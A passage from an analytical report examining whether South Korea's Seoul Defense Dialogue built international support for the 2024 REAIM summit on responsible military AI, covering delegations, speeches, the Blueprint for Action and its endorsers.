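The working group's subject in 2026 differed from that of the Dialogue's AI sessions. Won was worried about attackers who use AI to break into networks, while the 2023 session "AI in the Battlefield" was about armed forces using AI to choose targets or advise commanders. Both subjects come under "AI and security" in a conference programme, but they need different remedies.

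The measures that help against an attacker with AI are mostly technical and have to work fast. Defenders can report flaws to one another, repair them sooner, rehearse their response and use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In May, South Korea's financial regulator discussed measures to encourage financial companies to use AI in their defences. Developers can restrict access to their most capable models. Diplomacy also helps, since states can agree not to attack hospitals or power grids and can pursue criminals across borders. A declaration on responsible military AI would do very little, because the people who steal cryptocurrency for North Korea will not follow it.

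When an army uses AI in its weapons, the concerns are control and responsibility, as named in the 2023 session's title. Its lawyers can check a system against the law of war before it enters service, and its engineers can test how often the software makes mistakes. Fixing security flaws in the software does not resolve these concerns, because a perfectly secure targeting system can still pick out the wrong building. In his 2025 speech, Zaqy Mohamad also treated cyber security and military AI separately, linking the first to the UN and the second to REAIM (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2025).

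The division between AI as a military tool and AI as a threat is unclear when an armed force uses AI for its own cyber operations. A cyber command that searches an enemy's networks with a frontier model is using a military tool, but the enemy sees an AI-equipped attacker. Such operations need the safeguards that apply to other weapons, since malicious software can spread beyond its target and shut down a civilian hospital. The systems discussed in the AI sessions also need secure software. An intruder who alters the data in a commander's AI assistant could mislead the commander without touching a weapon, and human checks are less effective if the person checking sees only false information.

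Cyber commands also have a reason to resist the most obvious remedy, which is to share the flaws they find in widely used software. A flaw is useful to a military hacker only until someone repairs it, so a government that shares everything it finds gives up some of its means of attack. Frontier AI probably weakens the case for secrecy. If several countries' models can find the same flaw within weeks, a government that keeps it secret gains a short advantage and leaves its own networks open to anyone else who finds it. Governments that accept this reasoning should be more willing to share flaws with allies than they were before 2026, but they will still hesitate to share them at a meeting of 30 delegations.

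## Whether the forum built support for the 2024 REAIM summit

The claim about the Dialogue and REAIM is that the defence ministry used the forum to promote responsible military AI and won support there for the Seoul summit. The second part is much harder to show. It would mean that some government sent a delegation in September 2024, or endorsed the summit's document, because of something that happened at the Dialogue. A speech or meeting in which the ministry asked for that support would be fair evidence, though a change in a government's position afterwards would be better.

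Most editions of the Dialogue were held too early or too late to build support for the 2024 summit. South Korea had no summit to promote before February 2023, when *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* (Kang, 2023) reported from the first summit in The Hague that Seoul would host the second. Only the October 2023 Dialogue fell between the two summits. The 2024 plenaries began on 11 September, the morning after governments endorsed the summit's document at its closing session. The 2022 edition may still be relevant, because a minister from the Netherlands, which started REAIM, was due to give a keynote there.

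### The Dutch minister's keynote in 2022

Kajsa Ollongren, the Dutch defence minister, was due to share the forum's keynote slot with the South Korean president's national security adviser on 7 September 2022. Two weeks later the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, told the UN General Assembly that the Netherlands would host a summit on military AI the following February. Ollongren's ministry was helping to organise it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022). She very probably knew of the plan when she went to Seoul, and defence officials from 54 countries would have been a good audience for it.

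No text of her speech appears to be public, so it is unknown whether she told them. Asia Economy's report on the opening covers the address by the Korean defence minister, Lee Jong-sup, who said the war in Ukraine showed a new form of warfare that drew on advanced science and technology. Neither that report nor the programme in *Vietnam attends Seoul Defence Dialogue 2022* (2022), from Vietnam's state radio, VOV, mentions AI.

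In the autumn of 2022 the Netherlands was seeking participants for its own REAIM summit in The Hague, so even a keynote devoted to REAIM would have been Dutch lobbying at a Korean forum. President Yoon Suk Yeol and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, agreed on 17 November to co-host that summit. Their joint statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap* (2022), mentions earlier talks on defence cooperation between the defence ministers at an Asian security conference in June and between the foreign ministers in Seoul in September. It does not mention the Dialogue, where Ollongren had been due to speak ten weeks before the agreement. The omission proves little, because the statement does not explain how the two governments came to share the summit.

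In *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*, the Dutch government explained why South Korea was a suitable co-host. It cited the sessions on AI and international security that South Korea had held at the World Emerging Security Forum, another annual conference of the Korean government, and the country's experience of organising a large cyberspace conference in 2013. The Dialogue would have been an obvious example if it had been known for work on military AI.

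### October 2023, the one Dialogue between the summits

By October 2023 the defence ministry had known for eight months that South Korea would host the next REAIM summit, and it put a session called "AI in the Battlefield" on the forum's programme. The session covered control and responsibility, as REAIM did. The timing and the shared subjects are the best evidence from before September 2024 that the ministry was building support for the summit.

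This evidence is thin, though. The published previews do not connect the session with REAIM, and no statement from a speaker or the ministry making that connection has been found. The format was also poorly suited to recruiting governments, because the session ran at the same time as another panel and none of the plenaries, which a host could expect every delegation to attend, was about AI.

Heng Chee How, Singapore's senior minister of state for defence, spoke in the Indo-Pacific plenary on 18 October, the same day as the AI panel. In *Speech by Senior Minister of State Mr Heng Chee How*, Heng (2023) called for an open regional order, practical cooperation and steady communication. His example of practical cooperation was a set of arrangements for navies that meet unexpectedly at sea, which South Korea and Singapore had helped to develop. He did not mention AI or REAIM, although Singapore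 would host a regional REAIM meeting about four months later. That made him a likely person to promote the summit, so if the Korean hosts were asking guests to do so, they apparently did not ask him.

The known accounts of bilateral meetings at the 2022 and 2023 editions don't mention REAIM either. These accounts are short and selective, and a Korean official could easily have asked a visitor informally to send someone to the summit without leaving a record. But such a request would be routine diplomacy, and the ministry could have made it by telephone without the forum.

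### One week in September 2024

The 2024 edition has a much firmer connection with REAIM. On 3 June, about a hundred days before the summit, South Korea's foreign ministry called together officials from the defence ministry, the three armed services, two defence research institutes and the data protection regulator. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) reported that they agreed to "create synergy" among three events in one week, which were the REAIM summit, the Seoul Defense Dialogue and a meeting with the defence ministers of the member states of the UN Command, the multinational force that has helped to uphold the Korean armistice since 1953.

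| September 2024 | Event | Organiser | Foreign defence ministers known to have come for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | REAIM summit | Foreign and defence ministries | Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, Finland |
| 10 | Meeting with UN Command member states | Defence ministry | Netherlands, Canada |
| 11–12 | Main sessions of the 13th Dialogue | Defence ministry | Finland, Canada, Cameroon, Mongolia |

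The foreign ministry did not say what the synergy would consist of. Most likely, it meant that ministers could attend several events on one trip. A defence minister who would not travel a long way for a two-day conference on AI might do so for three events, two of them at the same hotel, the Lotte in central Seoul. The Dialogue could have helped the summit like this despite coming after it, because ministers accept invitations weeks in advance. This is the most believable form of the claim, and it could be true even if nobody at the Dialogue discussed AI.

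Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, was in South Korea from 9 to 11 September for both the summit and the Dialogue, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Meeting between Foreign Minister of Korea and Defence Minister* (2024). He also brought a large business delegation, so he may have had other reasons to come. He is the only defence minister from abroad whom the published accounts clearly place at both events. Ruben Brekelmans, Ollongren's successor, combined REAIM with the UN Command meeting, while Canada's Bill Blair combined the UN Command meeting with the Dialogue. Singapore sent its defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, to the summit and Heng to the Dialogue. Holding the events in the same week probably saved some travel, but the UN Command meeting may have attracted ministers as strongly as the Dialogue did, and coming to Seoul did not commit a minister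 to endorsing anything.

The defence ministry played a large and public part in the summit itself. According to an article in The Asia Business Daily, the two host ministries prepared the event together at every stage. More than 2,000 people registered, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024) from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In his welcoming remarks, Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun called military AI a "double-edged sword" that improves armed forces' capabilities but causes harm if they misuse it. He also called for "thorough standards and norms" and promised that his ministry would work with other countries to keep AI within ethical limits, as The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reported. The next day he gave a keynote at the ministers' roundtable.

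The ministry therefore promoted responsible military AI that week to a bigger audience than the Dialogue has ever had. It also promoted Korean weapons. Korean companies filled the hotel lobby with AI demonstrations and advertised their products to the delegates. At a meeting on the first afternoon, Kim told Brekelmans he hoped Korean firms would take part in Dutch arms purchases, according to The Korea Times. Kim's meeting with Ng is the only bilateral talk of the week in which REAIM is known to have come up. Ng thanked South Korea for hosting the summit and for its work on international norms, according to *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence. Singapore already supported the summit as a co-host.

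When the Dialogue opened on 11 September, most speakers talked about subjects other than REAIM. The Asia Business Daily's report on Kim's speech, *Kim Yong-hyun*, covers North Korea, unification and cooperation with NATO. It includes his praise for the previous day's UN Command meeting as a model of joint effort, but does not mention REAIM, which had closed the same day as that meeting. Blair thanked Kim for the UN Command meeting. The full text of his speech, in the Government of Canada's *Minister of National Defence Remarks at the Seoul Defence Dialogue* (2024), covers China, the Arctic, sanctions and submarines and does not mention AI.

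Heng was the exception, and he followed up on the summit from the main stage. Back on the same Indo-Pacific panel, Heng (2024), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Mr Heng Chee How*, proposed that states develop shared norms for cyberspace, space and AI before disputes arose there. He named REAIM and its co-hosts and said such platforms were needed to shape norms on responsible use. He had not spoken on the subject in 2023, which suggests that the summit influenced what people said at the Dialogue more than the Dialogue influenced the summit.

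REAIM's own experts followed up on the summit elsewhere. The Global Commission on REAIM, a group that grew out of the Hague summit to advise on definitions and rules, held a regional meeting on 11 September and a symposium on 12 September. HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea* (2024) lists the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry as the venue and a Seoul law academy as the supporting partner. The Dialogue met on the same two days, so the organisers probably did not intend to use it to continue the summit.

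### What governments endorsed

The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding declaration. Sixty-one states supported it, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Under the Blueprint, armed forces should comply with international law when they use AI, hold humans responsible and accountable, and make sure that systems are reliable. They should also ensure "appropriate" human involvement and make systems more explainable, so that people can find out why a system produced a given result.

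Some parts of the Blueprint are more specific, covering the risk assessments states should make and confidence-building measures, which make rivals less likely to misread each other. It calls on states to prevent the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorist groups, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, a Reuters report by Lee, quotes Brekelmans as saying that the first summit had been more about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". Korean officials admitted to Reuters that much of the Blueprint repeated principles from elsewhere, such as a 2023 American declaration.

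Endorsing the Blueprint committed a government to little, because the document has no legal force and the word "appropriate" leaves each army to decide how much human involvement is enough. Even so, at least 35 of the 96 governments that sent representatives had not endorsed it by the close. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives a lower figure of 30 and names China, India and Israel among them. South Korea had not invited Russia.

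China's absence was the biggest loss, because it had supported the Call to Action in The Hague. The foundation suggests that Beijing wanted no obstacle to its military competition with the United States, and that it preferred rules made at the UN, which had recently adopted China's resolution on AI, to rules it saw as dominated by the West. A panel at a Korean defence forum could not have changed either motive.

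### Where the support more probably came from

Much of the support already existed. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from a security policy centre in Geneva, counts 57 states behind the Call to Action in February 2023. The Seoul total was 61, only four higher. Since China was in the first group but not the second, at least five states were new, and more if others also dropped out. But most of the 61 had probably accepted a similar text eight months before the Dialogue held its AI session.

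The Korean foreign ministry was the more visible of the two hosts. An ambassador led the team that prepared the Seoul summit, and the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, chaired the ministers' roundtable. His predecessor, Park Jin, had represented South Korea in The Hague, where he told delegates from more than 80 countries that AI made him think of *The Terminator* and that no country was free from the challenges it posed (*Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*). The Dutch government also mentioned REAIM in its account of President Yoon's state visit in December 2023, *Netherlands receives President Yoon Suk Yeol of the Republic of Korea*. South Korea's annual disarmament conference with the UN was another channel. UNODA reported that same month, in *High Representative calls for responsible use of AI in the military domain* (2023), that the UN's high representative for disarmament had called there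 for the responsible use of military AI.

South Korea also shared the hosting with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The summit therefore had hosts on three continents, and the co-hosts could approach governments with which Seoul had weaker ties. Between the summits the organisers held regional meetings for Asia, for Africa, for Latin America, for Europe and North America, and for the Middle East and Central Asia, according to Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024), from the Dutch embassy in Seoul. Singapore hosted the Asian meeting in February 2024.

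These meetings were much better suited to winning support than the Dialogue was. They dealt only with military AI, formed part of the REAIM process, and gave governments a chance to object before the hosts asked for an endorsement. The Dialogue offered one short session to people who had come to Seoul mainly for other reasons. No government is known to have cited a regional meeting as a reason for its endorsement, so the evidence for the meetings' influence is also circumstantial, but there is much more of it than there is for the Dialogue's.

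The ministry does not appear to have published the names of the 56 countries it expected at the 2023 Dialogue, which makes it hard to compare them with the 61 endorsers. Even a large overlap would be weak evidence that the Dialogue built support. The ministry mostly invites South Korea's allies, arms customers and diplomatic partners, and those governments were always more likely than others to support a document from a Korean summit.

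A proper test would look only at states that stayed out of the Call to Action in February 2023 and compare how often they endorsed the Blueprint in September 2024. If those at the October Dialogue did so much more often than similar states that did not attend, the forum might deserve some credit. Even that would be weak evidence, because perhaps only five or ten states changed position in all, and a round of regional meetings took place in between. India's case is also a reason not to expect too much from attendance, since an Indian expert was due to speak at the Dialogue's Cyber Working Group in 2023 and India still did not endorse the Blueprint.

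### After the Seoul summit

South Korea and the Netherlands raised military AI at the UN General Assembly that autumn, which led to resolution 79/239. Morocco, one of the states that submitted views under the resolution, cited the REAIM summits as background. The resolution is the main result of the two governments' campaign outside REAIM, and diplomats in New York produced it.

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and the Netherlands again co-hosted. Brekelmans (2026), in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, told the delegates that their presence showed REAIM was "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay". Attendance overstates the strength of a process that aims for agreement, since more than a third of the governments represented in Seoul had not endorsed the Blueprint when that summit ended.

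The 2025 Dialogue preceded the A Coruña summit as the 2023 edition had preceded the Seoul summit, but in 2025 the evidence includes a speech as well as the timing. Zaqy Mohamad recommended REAIM to the AI plenary five months before A Coruña, the third summit. This is the clearest known case of someone using the Dialogue to promote REAIM ahead of a summit, but the speaker was a Singaporean minister and the summit was in Spain.
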